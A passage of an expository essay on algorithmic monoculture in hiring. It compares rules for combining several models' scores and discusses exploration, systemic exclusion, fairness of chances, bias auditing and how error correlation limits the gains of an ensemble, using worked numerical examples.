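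The median has drawbacks too. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of how to combine test results for AI models, notes two criticisms: the median ignores a lot of information, and it cannot separate candidates who share the same middle score. Ties would be common if, say, five models each graded applicants from 1 to 5.

Taking the highest score makes sense when models miss real strengths more often than they report false ones. If they never report false ones, no score exceeds the true value, so the highest is always the closest. In particle physics, *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) evaluates several rules for combining anomaly-detection models and notes that the maximum is sensitive to subtle anomalies that any single model detects. It also describes a compromise that splits the models into random groups, takes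 the highest score in each group and averages the results.

Real scores give some evidence that the maximum is noisier than the mean. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) used reviewers' scores for 119 telescope-time proposals, each with at least six scores. It randomly split each proposal's scores in half, combined each half by the same rule, and counted how often the two resulting rankings ordered a pair of proposals differently. Over 1,000 repetitions, the maximum led to much more disagreement than the mean. This test is useful because it doesn't require knowing which proposals were best, but it cannot detect a bias that all the reviewers share, since both halves would reproduce it.

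A plain mean also works best when the models are about equally accurate. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 10 for one model and 20 for another. The plain mean of the two has an error of about 11.2, which is worse than the better model alone. Giving the better model four times the weight reduces the error to about 8.9. The designer therefore needs some record of how accurate each model has been.

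### Combining ranks instead of scores

Scores from different vendors may not be comparable, since one vendor may give a probability of success and another a mark out of 100. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that an average is meaningful only if the scale is not too arbitrary, whereas a median requires only that the values can be ordered from low to high.

Suppose three models give one applicant scores of 95, 60 and 60, and all give another 72. The second applicant has the higher mean, 72 against 71.7. If the models reported the squares of these scores, the scores would stay in the same order, but the first applicant would have the higher mean. The second applicant has the higher median on both scales.

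One solution is to discard the scores and combine the ranks. Search engines often merge results from several methods, so researchers have studied this choice for decades. *The Fusion Tax* (2026) reviews this work and recommends combining scores if they can be put on a common scale and one method is reliably stronger, because this preserves the stronger method's confidence. It describes ranks as safer when the scores are not comparable or the methods are about equally good.

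The simplest rank-based rule is the Borda count, which ranks applicants by their average place. In the example with W, X, Y and Z, X has the best average because it comes second on both lists, so the Borda count puts X first, as the calculation of expected worth did. The Kemeny rule, as *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) defines it, picks the order that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs. It is less helpful here because all 12 orders that put X above Y tie, each disagreeing with the two lists on five pairs.

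Each rule suits a particular kind of error. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treat each ranking as a noisy report of a correct order and ask when a given rule picks the most likely answer. The Kemeny rule finds the most likely order if each ranking orders any two candidates correctly with the same probability, as the Mallows model assumes. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a version of their result for the Borda count, which finds the candidate most likely to be best if the best candidate is half as likely to be ranked second as first, half as likely to be ranked third as second, and so on. Candidate A fits this pattern in the three-candidate example, with chances of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of being ranked first, second and third.

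Some rules have no such justification. Conitzer and Sandholm show this for the Bucklin rule, which orders candidates by their median place and breaks ties by the size of the majority that ranks them at least that high. They construct a group of three rankings and a group of four for which the rule gives the same order, with candidate a ahead of candidate b. When they combine all seven rankings, the rule puts b ahead of a. If the rankings are independent, two groups that support the same order should still support it when combined.

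All of these results require the models' errors to be independent. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that without this requirement, any voting rule gives the best estimate for some pattern of errors. A designer who does not know how the models' errors are related therefore has no general way to tell which rule is right.

The choice of rule also affects how applicants behave. Some improve their score on a particular test without getting better at the job, for example by filling a CV with keywords. Suppose this trick adds 20 points on one of ten models, while real training adds 5 points on all ten. The trick raises the average by 2 points and training raises it by 5. If only the highest score counts, the trick can raise the result by the full 20 points. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that averaging can discourage gaming for this reason, as long as real improvement raises the average more than tricks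 do.

### Repeated hiring and exploration

In the cases so far, each firm hires once, with fixed information. Over time, though, firms learn about the people they hire and nothing comparable about the people they reject. Hedden and Raghavan regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, because if a shared ranking misjudges someone, every firm might reject that person and none would discover the mistake.

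The problem is treated as a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error. At each step someone chooses one of several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option they chose. A greedy chooser always takes the option that looks best so far and never tries another just to learn about it.

Greedy choice can permanently abandon the better option. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and people start with one trial of each. There is a 16% chance that the better option fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average then stays at zero while the worse one's stays above zero, so no greedy chooser ever tries the better option again.

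Adding initial trials may only slowly reduce the risk that everyone abandons the better option. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when two options are close in quality, the chance that nobody ever returns to the better one is at least some constant divided by the square root of the number of initial trials. Four times as many trials may only halve it. Pessimism about uncertain options does not prevent such failures, but a small share of optimists, who give uncertain options the benefit of the doubt, can produce much of the missing information for everyone.

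A firm that hires several people might experiment a little for its own benefit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make a short series of choices, so what they learn from trying something new can improve their later choices. In the paper's main model, with two uncertain options and a small cost for each try, collective learning still fails with positive probability in every case covered. Each person explores for their own benefit and stops sooner than would be best for those who come later.

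#### Separate groups learn more

Hedden and Raghavan compare one greedy group, in which everyone sees all past results, with several greedy groups that each see only their own results. All groups start with the same trials. Learning fails if the final combined data from all groups do not show that the better option is better.

They prove in Theorem 1 that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to fail than polyculture. They also prove that a greedy group eventually settles on one option forever. Suppose that, given the initial trials, a group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option. Under monoculture there is only one group, so learning fails 20% of the time. With five separate groups, learning fails only if all five settle on the worse option, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000. If the groups split, some keep testing each option, and the combined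 data eventually show which is better.

In simulations over 1,000 choices, more groups meant fewer failures, in line with the theorem. But success here depends on what an outsider with everyone's data could work out, and the groups never see one another's data. In the example, each of the five groups still has a 20% chance of using the worse option forever, so the average person ends up no better off than under monoculture. Separate groups produce better evidence, but somebody has to pool it before anyone can act on it.

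A shared system can also explore on purpose. Some bandit algorithms add a bonus to options with uncertain payoffs, so they keep testing people who might have been unlucky. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company in which such an algorithm selected a more demographically diverse group than greedy algorithms did. They worry that users will not accept a worse recommendation today so that others can have better ones later, but they note that Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already experiment with what they show people, and that differences among users can produce some exploration without anyone planning it.

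#### A simulation of repeated hiring

In Theorem 1, everyone can choose the same option at once, but two firms cannot employ the same person full time. Even with a shared ranking, ten firms must hire ten different people, so they learn about ten people in every round. Hedden and Raghavan built a second simulation to test whether this is enough exploration.

It had 100 candidates and 200 rounds, and the number of firms varied. Each candidate had a fixed probability of doing well in any round. In each round, the firms took turns hiring the remaining candidate who looked best on their own current information, and all candidates became available again in the next round. After every round, all firms saw who had worked where and how well each person had done.

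The systems differed in what the firms knew at the start. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same five initial trials of each candidate, while in the polyculture each firm saw its own five. The ensemble pooled all of the polyculture's trials, so with ten firms it began with 50 trials per candidate. Hedden and Raghavan ran the polyculture both with a fixed hiring order and with a new random order each round.

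One measure was regret, the gap between the hires' total performance and what firms would have got by hiring the truly best people every time. A second measure was the number of candidates an outside observer with all the information would wrongly place in or out of the top group at the end.

On average over 1,000 runs, both versions of polyculture beat the ordinary monoculture on both measures. The ensemble had much lower regret than any of the others, so pooling improved hiring from round to round. Although the ensemble was also greedy, it let the observer identify the best candidates at the end about as well as polyculture did.

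Part of polyculture's lead over ordinary monoculture in identifying the best people comes from extra initial data rather than from exploration. The observer of a ten-firm polyculture starts with 50 trials per candidate, while the observer of the monoculture starts with five. The ensemble and the polyculture start with the same total amount of data, so comparing them is fairer.

Firms in the model also share far more information than they normally would. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that employers rarely publish performance reviews, but say they let every firm see every hire's results to keep the model manageable. If firms saw only their own employees' results, their views of the candidates would stay further apart, and they would have to guess what their rivals had learned by looking at whom those rivals hired. Banihashem and colleagues say it is an open question how greedy learners fare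 when they see only part of the history, even when each person makes a single choice.

Candidates in the simulation also have the same chance of doing well at every firm and never improve or decline, so one firm's old results are always relevant to another. In practice, someone who failed in one workplace may do well in the next. A pooled record would then need to show where each result came from, and an ensemble that just added the results together could count one firm's bad experience against a candidate everywhere.

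## The case that a shared ensemble still shuts out the same people

Pooling several models can make a shared ranking more accurate, but every firm still works from the same list. Hedden and Raghavan describe Kyle Behm, a job applicant turned down by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. An ensemble would have diluted this mistake if only one model in ten had made it, and Behm might well have found a job. But if most of the models had made it, he would still have been ranked low at every firm.

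### Why accuracy may not be enough

The objection to systemic exclusion is about scale. As Peng and Garg summarise their view, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman hold that an arbitrary decision is not generally a moral problem on its own, but becomes one at scale, when it can keep a person out of most of the opportunities in an important part of life. A recruiter who throws out CVs in a certain typeface denies an applicant one job, but if every employer in the industry uses software with the same quirk, the applicant may have to change career.

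A more accurate ranking has fewer such quirks and gives firms a better reason for the rejections that remain, but the people near the bottom still have nowhere else to go. Jain and colleagues, who include Creel, develop this point with a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors have all the wealth and respect, and a contest at the age of sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the society chose warriors purely on merit and gave all children the same training from birth, Jain and colleagues, following Fishkin, think that children with a gift for scholarship or crafts would still have a fair complaint, because only one set of talents leads to a good life. They add that relying on a single test magnifies its flaws, since a child who would make a fine warrior but does badly on the test has no other way to show it.

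Jain and colleagues value variety among the models in a shared ensemble only if it opens opportunities to different people. If diverse models "all deliver opportunity to the same small group of people", their diversity makes no material difference.

Creel (2025), in *Ethics of Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Exclusion*, asked whether it is unfair for an algorithm's quirks to consistently exclude a small number of people, and whether the unfairness depends on a link with bias. Hedden and Raghavan summarise an unpublished manuscript in which she argues that the harm is more than discrimination. She uses contractualism, the theory that a rule is wrong if the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every firm rejects could reasonably reject the whole system if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion and not just move it to other people.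 She prefers that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

On this view, a defender of the shared ensemble has to show both that it is accurate and that no cheap alternative would leave fewer people with nothing.

### Ten firms that each interview a quarter of the applicants

In this example, applicants' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten firms each interview the top-scoring quarter of applicants, as in one of the simulations by Kim and colleagues. The ensemble ranks applicants by their mean score from ten independent models. The table shows how far the ensemble helps by giving an applicant's chance of getting no interviews.

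| | True value 1.0 | True value 0.5 | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Ten independent models | 0.001% | 2.6% | 49% |
| Shared ensemble of the ten | 2% | 88% | 75% |

With one model, the top quarter of scores begins at 0.754, so an applicant worth 1.0 misses out if the model scores them more than 0.246 too low, which happens 31% of the time. The probability that ten independent models all do this is about nine in a million.

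Averaging the ten scores cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.158 and moves the cutoff to 0.683. The applicant worth 1.0 now misses the cutoff only if the average error is below −0.317, about two standard deviations below zero. The applicant worth 0.5 needs an average error above 0.183 to reach it, which happens only 12% of the time.

The ensemble therefore identifies nearly all the clearly qualified people whom a single model would have missed, but it makes rejection more certain for borderline applicants, who need a lucky error to be accepted. Applicants with a true value above about 0.65, who make up 26% of the pool, do better with the ensemble than with one shared model, and those with a lower value do worse. An applicant with a true value of 0.5 is worse off with the ensemble, despite being better than 69% of the pool.

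The firms conduct the same number of interviews in all three cases, an average of 2.5 per applicant. Under either shared ranking, a quarter of the applicants get ten interviews each and the rest get none. With separate models, about half of the applicants get at least one interview, and they average about five each.

This wider spread means that firms interview weaker candidates on average. The people on a firm's interview list have an average true value of 1.14 if the firm uses its own model, 1.26 if it uses the ensemble, and 1.27 if it has perfect knowledge. The loss from using separate models instead of the ensemble is about a tenth of what firms gain over interviewing at random. Whether that is small enough to make separate models an alternative in Creel's sense is a matter of judgement.

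### If the number of places is fixed

In the example, each firm keeps the same cutoff whatever the others do. Peng and Garg reply that when the number of places is fixed, separate rankings leave just as many people without one as a shared ranking does. Suppose there are jobs for a quarter of the applicants in total, and firms hire directly from their rankings. With separate models, each firm would have to raise its cutoff from 0.754 to about 1.47, which only about 9% of its scores exceed. The table gives the chance of getting no job.

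| | True value 1.0 | True value 0.5 | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Ten independent models | 15% | 77% | 75% |
| Shared ensemble of the ten | 2% | 88% | 75% |

Separate models no longer help the borderline applicant, whose chance of getting no job rises from 2.6% to 77%, which is higher than under one shared model. Both separate models and the ensemble move jobs from borderline applicants to better ones, but the ensemble moves more jobs.

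Peng and Garg conclude that the main question in markets like this is who goes without a place, not how many people do. They complain that a single shared model leaves out too many of the best applicants. An ensemble of good, independent models largely solves this problem.

Fixed capacity also weakens the contractualist objection on its own terms. Creel asks for an alternative that reduces exclusion rather than just moving it to someone else, but no way of ranking applicants can do that when the number of jobs is fixed.

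Jain and colleagues would probably reply that this assumes too much. They criticise looking at one decision point at a time, because it turns equal opportunity into a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. In the warrior society, the remedy is to value scholars and craftspeople too, so that fewer people depend on the contest. That is a good reason to create more kinds of opportunity, but replacing a shared ensemble with ten separate rankings does not create any unless it changes how many people firms want to hire.

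An ensemble can also offer more than one way to qualify. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all colleges accept only the SAT and the other half only the ACT, a rival US admissions test. If every college then accepts a student's better result, all colleges share one ranking, but students can choose the exam that suits them and still apply everywhere. Students with the time and money to prepare for both exams lose an advantage, because taking both no longer lets them apply to a second group of colleges with fewer competitors.

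Accepting the better result amounts to using an ensemble that takes the maximum. In the ten-firm example, this ensemble would hire the same people as the separate models do, so the applicant worth 0.5 would still have a 77% chance of getting nothing. That is only a little better than the 88% under the mean, and it raises the chance that the applicant worth 1.0 gets nothing from 2% to 15%.

### The same people every year

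Even if the number of jobs is fixed, it may matter whether the same people go without one each time. Hedden and Raghavan consider a market where every job lasts a year and everyone then applies again. Critics might expect that under a shared ranking some people would always have work and others would face long-term unemployment, while separate rankings would spread the jobs more evenly over time.

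Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared ensemble would keep shutting out the same people. A reasonable ranking would account for recent performance and new qualifications, so it would change from year to year. Separate rankings can also keep leaving out the same person. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is left out again. Under separate rankings, the order in which firms hire adds some variety, but pooling information tends to reduce variety because accurate judgements do not change much unless the applicants do. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate rankings could produce more inequality over time than an ordinary shared ranking, since they use more information.

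The same reasoning applies more strongly to an ensemble. Suppose the applicants in the fixed-capacity example apply again a year later, with the same true values but new, independent errors. Of those who had no job in the first year, 89% have none in the second under one shared model, 93% under ten separate models and 96% under the ensemble, which is the most accurate of the three systems.

Whether this is unfair depends partly on how people come to have their true values. Jain and colleagues stress that early success brings training, contacts and confidence, which lead to more success. A year without work might leave an applicant less skilled and with a weaker CV, so even an ensemble that measured ability perfectly would base new decisions partly on the effects of its earlier ones. This objection applies to any accurate selection, however many rankings firms use, but applicants have the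 least chance of being selected by luck under the ensemble.

### Whether an interview is worth having without the job

Creel focuses on software that decides which applications a person will read. She defines a chance as a score that guarantees human consideration, so an applicant whom the software screens out never had one. Hedden and Raghavan disagree, and compare hiring to a sports league with playoffs. A team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. Likewise, they argue, an applicant has a chance while preparing the application, even if the software later rejects it.

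Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing the screen is worth much to someone who does not get the job. It may bring some encouragement or interview practice, and if human consideration is valuable in itself, as some people think, there is reason to share it more widely. But an applicant who passes the screen, gets no interview and never hears about it has gained little. They therefore judge the systems by who gets jobs, and they assume that algorithms make the whole decision. They expect that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms will be too.

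That inference is less secure when interviews reveal something new. Suppose the true value in the first table covers only what an application can show, and an applicant worth 0.5 on paper has a strength that any interviewer would notice. This person has a 97% chance of getting at least one interview under ten separate models, but a 12% chance under the ensemble. Adding more models of the same kind to the ensemble would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the applicant's value on paper more precise. In this case, how interviews are spread across applicants can change who gets the job, even if the number of jobs is fixed.

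In the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, each position received 2,404 applications on average, too many for people to review by hand, so the researchers treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. They point out that people who apply to two employers may reasonably expect two separate evaluations. They also cite evidence that long unemployment damages health and finances, and note that repeated rejection may lead some people to stop looking for work.

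Separate screening is not always better at finding hidden strengths. It reaches more people with the same number of interviews, so fewer interviews go to the applicants who look best on paper. Firms do worse as a result if interviews mostly confirm what the application showed, but firms and applicants may both gain if interviews often overturn first impressions.

#### When firms compete for the same interviewees

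A shared ranking can also leave jobs unfilled, contrary to the assumption that the number of hires is fixed. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* models firms that can interview only a limited number of people. All firms see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's probability of passing an interview. Firms make offers to everyone who passes, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random.

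Suppose ten firms can each interview 5% of the applicants, and an applicant who passes one firm's interview would pass them all. Each applicant's score is their chance of passing, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every firm interviews the top 5%, just under 5% of applicants get a job. If the firms divide the top half between them and interview each person once, 37.5% do. The scores are the same in both cases, so making them more accurate would not solve the problem. An ensemble would cause the same congestion if every firm started at the top of its list.

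Hedden and Raghavan treat congestion as a small caveat, and it need not be permanent. In this example, no firm can do better by departing from the divided arrangement on its own. A firm that adds an applicant whom another firm is already interviewing has at most a 50% chance of hiring that person, no better than its chance with someone from the middle of the ranking whom nobody else is interviewing. But firms need to know whom their rivals are interviewing, and the paper finds that they cannot generally work this out from their own records. The fixed-capacity reply is therefore most convincing where firms can continue down the list until they fill their places, and less convincing where each has one short round of interviews.

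#### When places can increase

Peng and Garg acknowledge that capacity is not fixed in every field. A lender that can raise more money whenever it finds good borrowers has no set number of loans to give. In such a market, separate models can reduce the number of people whom everyone rejects, and a shared ensemble loses that benefit.

Lenders might not keep their cutoffs where they are, though. When ten lenders judge the same borrower independently, the borrower can go to whichever lender has made the largest error in their favour. Peng and Garg call this a winner's curse, meaning that a firm that makes an offer tends to have overestimated the applicant. In the first table, the applicant worth 0.5 scores above 0.754 with at least one model 97% of the time. If loans to such people lose money, lenders will eventually raise their cutoffs, and much of the extra access will disappear. If the loans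 are worth making, lenders sharing an ensemble could serve the same borrowers by lowering their cutoff. Separate models have a clearer advantage when lenders are too cautious to do that.

### Whether fairness requires a chance for everyone

Some philosophers think a fair system must give people chances, whatever the outcome. John Broome argues that if several people have equal claims to something they cannot divide, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. If their claims are unequal, he thinks their chances should be proportional to their claims. On this view, a system that always gives the job to the highest-ranked person would be unfair to someone who is nearly as good.

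Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that Broome's view, that people should get chances in proportion to their claims, applies to jobs. Some candidates are better than others, and fairness might require giving the job to whoever has the strongest claim. They note that Broome offers no real argument for his view, saying only that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance.

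They also argue that a shared ranking could be the fairer choice even if Broome is right. Suppose two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%. Giving the job to the stronger one misses the ideal by 10 percentage points for each candidate, while tossing a coin misses it by 40. So a system that gives everyone some chance can be further from the ideal than one that gives weaker candidates none.

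This reply works when one candidate is clearly better, but it fails when they are close. If the ideal chances are 52% and 48%, tossing a coin is off by 2 points, while always choosing the stronger candidate is off by 48. Broome's principle therefore applies most strongly near the cutoff, where an ensemble also makes the largest difference.

In a market where the top quarter of applicants get an interview, two applicants worth 0.70 and 0.65 have chances of 46% and 42% under one shared model. With an ensemble of ten models their chances are 54% and 42%, and with a hundred models they are 69% and 31%. Under perfect knowledge, the first would always get an interview and the second never would. As accuracy improves, a small difference in merit has a larger effect on who gets an interview. For someone who thinks jobs should go to the best candidates, this is the purpose of a ranking. For Broome,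 it makes the system less fair, and one response would be a deliberate lottery between close candidates.

It is also unclear whether a model's error gives candidates a real chance. Nobody knows the error before applying, so everyone has some chance as far as anyone can tell. But if the model would always give the same CV the same score, the result was never open in the way a lottery is. Hedden and Raghavan point out that the same problem affects separate rankings, because once each firm's ranking and the hiring order are fixed, so is whether each candidate gets a job. Firms can also build randomness into a shared ranking, so the choice between one ranking and many does not decide whether people have real chances.

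### Whether a shared ranking makes bias easier to find

Systemic exclusion is more worrying when it falls on a particular race or gender. Hedden and Raghavan show that separate rankings don't necessarily protect against this. One biased model is more likely than ninety, but separate models can exclude a group without all ranking it at the bottom. Suppose 90 firms each hire one person from 100 candidates. A single shared model leaves a group of ten without jobs only if it ranks them in the bottom ten places. With separate models, even a candidate whom all 90 rank second can be out of work, if each model puts a different person first.

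Whether a shared model or separate models put groups at greater risk of exclusion depends on how the available models rank people. If nothing is known about the models, so that every ranking is equally likely, any given group faces the same risk under both systems. If every model ranks some group at the bottom, a shared model is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate models may not. If no model does this, a shared model cannot exclude a whole group, but separate models still might through an unlucky combination of rankings.

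An ensemble improves on the worst case of a single shared model if its models are biased against different groups. Suppose there are ten groups and each of ten models marks down a different one by 10 points. Every group's mean score then falls by 1 point, which leaves their relative positions unchanged. If all ten models mark down the same group, that group's mean score falls by the full 10 points. Peng and Garg say that their results do not address the worry that monoculture could spread such biases.

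Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may at least be easier to detect and correct under a shared ranking, because hiring outcomes follow directly from it. With separate rankings, outcomes depend on many models and on the order in which firms hire. Jain and colleagues observe that no single employer has the records to notice when applicants are rejected everywhere. One employer may think little of its software rejecting people with employment gaps, but if all employers' software does this, people who stopped work to care for a child may be unable to find any job.

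The pymetrics study gives this some support, because one vendor's records allowed Bommasani and colleagues to follow the same people across 156 employers. It also shows that totals can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all positions, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That is above the 0.8 threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign. But in about 11% of positions, the researchers found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants.

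A single ranking would have been simpler to check than the 555 models used for the 1,746 positions in the data, but one check would still not be enough, because firms can apply different cutoffs to the same ranking. Suppose one group scores 0.2 standard deviations lower than another on average. A firm that accepts 58% of the higher-scoring group accepts 50% of the lower-scoring one, a ratio of 0.86, and an auditor who looked only at this firm would find no cause for concern. A more selective firm that accepts 6.7% of the higher-scoring group accepts 4.5% of the other, a ratio of 0.67.

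These checks also work only for groups that someone has recorded. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on race for about 60% of applicants, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. The quirks that concern Creel may affect people who share no recorded group. An auditor comparing acceptance rates by race and gender would have had no reason to notice Behm.

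## How much difference between models is enough

In the ten-firm example, the shared ensemble cut a strong applicant's chance of getting no interview from 31% to 2%. This assumed that the ten models err independently, which Hedden and Raghavan find implausible because algorithms tend to learn from overlapping datasets and read the same résumés and LinkedIn profiles. How much of this improvement remains depends on the error correlation, which is 0 if two models' mistakes about the same applicants are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

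### The error of an average

Suppose that k models are equally accurate, each with an error variance of s², and that every pair of them has an error correlation of r. When their errors are added up, each model contributes its own variance, s², and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of rs². The mean is this sum divided by k, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by k²:

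error variance of the mean = (ks² + k(k − 1)rs²) / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding models reduces only the second term, (1 − r)/k. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) points out that the same formula gives the risk of a portfolio split equally between k assets, and that adding a model to an ensemble of k lowers the variance by s²(1 − r)/(k(k + 1)). The second model therefore provides half of the possible reduction, and the eleventh provides less than 1%.

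The mean of n independent models would have a variance of s²/n. Setting this equal to the formula above gives the number of independent models that would do as well as the k correlated ones:

effective number of models = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This number cannot exceed 1/r, however large k becomes. The idea goes back at least to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which described such upper bounds as "remarkably low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the same formula to estimate that nine language models used as judges, with an average error correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

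The table applies both formulas to the ten-firm example. The last two columns give the chance that the ensemble rejects the applicant with a true value of 1.0. A single model rejects this applicant 31% of the time.

| Error correlation | Effective number of ten models | Highest possible effective number | Rejected by ten models pooled | Rejected by unlimited models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit | 2% | 0% |
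| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 8% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 17% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 25% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 30% | 30% |

If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the ensemble's error is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for one model and 0.158 for ten independent models. The applicant's chance of rejection falls only from 31% to 25%, and adding more models of the same kind could not bring it below 24%. For firms, ten models with this correlation close about a third of the gap between one model's interview list and a perfect one, compared with nearly nine tenths for ten independent models. To halve the applicant's risk of rejection, ten models would need an error correlation of about 0.27 or lower.

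A better aggregation rule cannot remove this limit. For yes-or-no judgements, *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that when every pair of models has the same positive correlation, the error rate of even the best possible rule stays above a fixed level as the number of models grows. If every model scores an applicant too low by the same amount, no way of combining the scores can distinguish that applicant from a weaker one who was scored accurately.

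### Correlation and second chances

Correlated errors also weaken separate rankings, but how much depends on whether the number of places is fixed. The next table gives the same applicant's chance of getting no place.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 31% | 31% |
| Shared ensemble of ten | 2% | 25% |
| Ten separate models, fixed number of places | 15% | 27% |
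| Ten separate models, same cutoffs as one model | 0.001% | 4% |

When the number of places is fixed, the ensemble still does slightly better than separate rankings, although both lose most of their advantage over one shared model. If each firm keeps its cutoff instead, separate rankings still give the applicant something close to a second chance, but the ensemble does not.

A moderate correlation between models' errors can be low enough for separate firms to offer applicants second chances, but still too high for an ensemble to be much more accurate than one model. When ten firms rank applicants separately, the part of the error that their models don't share gives each applicant ten tries at a high score. Averaging the models cancels that part and leaves the shared error.

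### When a weaker model is worth adding

Real models are rarely equally accurate, so a designer may have to choose between a good model that resembles the others and a worse one that differs from them. For two models the answer is exact. Let the better model's error have a standard deviation of a, the weaker model's a standard deviation of b, and let r be their error correlation. The combination with the smallest error variance gives the weaker model this weight:

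weight of the weaker model = (a² − rab) / (a² + b² − 2rab)

The weaker model gets positive weight only if r, the correlation between the two models' errors, is below a/b, the ratio of the better model's error to the weaker model's. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) traces this result to a 1969 paper on forecasting by Bates and Granger. For the earlier pair of models, whose errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20, the ratio is 0.5. When their errors are independent, the best combination gives the weaker model a fifth of the weight and has an error of 8.9. At a correlation of 0.3, the weaker model gets about a tenth of the weight and the combined error is 9.8, hardly better than using the better model alone. At 0.5, the weaker model gets no weight.

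When the correlation is above 0.5, the weaker model's weight becomes negative. With a correlation of 0.8, the best combination is four thirds of the better model's score minus one third of the weaker model's. If the two scores are 70 and 76, the combined score is 68, which is lower than both. The weaker model tends to make the same errors as the better model, but larger, so when its score is higher, both scores are probably too high. In theory the combined error is 8.9, the same as with independent errors.

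Few designers could rely on this. Radchenko and colleagues show that when two forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, a small error in the estimated correlation can change the weights greatly, and that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, discusses the same problem in physics and warns that assuming a correlation of 1 is not always cautious. In the example, that assumption would imply that the combination makes no errors. In hiring, a negative weight would also let applicants improve their rank by doing badly on one of the tests.

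A plain mean needs a lower correlation between the models' errors than the best weights do, because it gives the weaker model half the weight however poor it is. The mean of two models beats the better one only if r is below (3a² − b²)/(2ab). If the weaker model's error is a quarter larger, the plain mean helps only when the correlation is below 0.575, while the best weights help at any correlation below 0.8. Even so, simple averages often do better in practice than weights that should be superior in theory. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes this as a puzzle. Part of the explanation is that the designer has to estimate the weights, and the estimates contain errors.

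The same test applies to a larger ensemble, with the existing ensemble in place of the better model. The mean of the ten models with a correlation of 0.6 has an error variance of 0.16. An eleventh model of the same kind has a correlation of 0.75 with the ensemble's error, just below the ratio of 0.8, and lowers the variance only to 0.159. A less accurate model, with a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.5, helps more if its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of each existing model. With its best weight of one quarter, it lowers the variance to 0.135, whereas even an unlimited number of models like the first ten could not get below 0.15. Once an ensemble contains several similar models, it is therefore worth accepting much lower accuracy in a new model if it is of a different kind.

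### Why disagreement can mislead

Error correlation is hard to measure in hiring because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done, but measuring disagreement between models requires only their scores. The 1994 identity about squared errors connects the two. The squared error of the models' mean score equals their average squared error minus their average squared difference from the mean. This holds because each model's error is the mean's error plus that model's difference from the mean. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the differences add up to zero.

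Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call the last term the ambiguity and emphasise that it can be estimated from cases whose correct answers are unknown. A firm could therefore calculate it for every applicant, including those it rejects. But it also needs the average error to know how good the ensemble is. For equally accurate models:

average disagreement = s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/k)

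Ten models that each have an error variance of 0.25, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, have an average disagreement of 0.09. So do ten models that each have an error variance of 0.1 and uncorrelated errors. Someone who saw only the scores would find the same amount of disagreement in both ensembles, even though the first ensemble's error variance is 0.16 and the second's is 0.01.

The models' average squared error about an applicant can never be smaller than their ambiguity, which measures how much they disagree. If they disagree widely, some of them must be badly wrong about that person, but if they agree closely, they could all be right or all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. In a simple test, their five networks learned faster when each new example was the one they disagreed about most. A hiring platform could similarly learn most by trying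 out applicants its models disagree about, but it would never discover people whom all its models underrate in the same way.

#### What later theory adds

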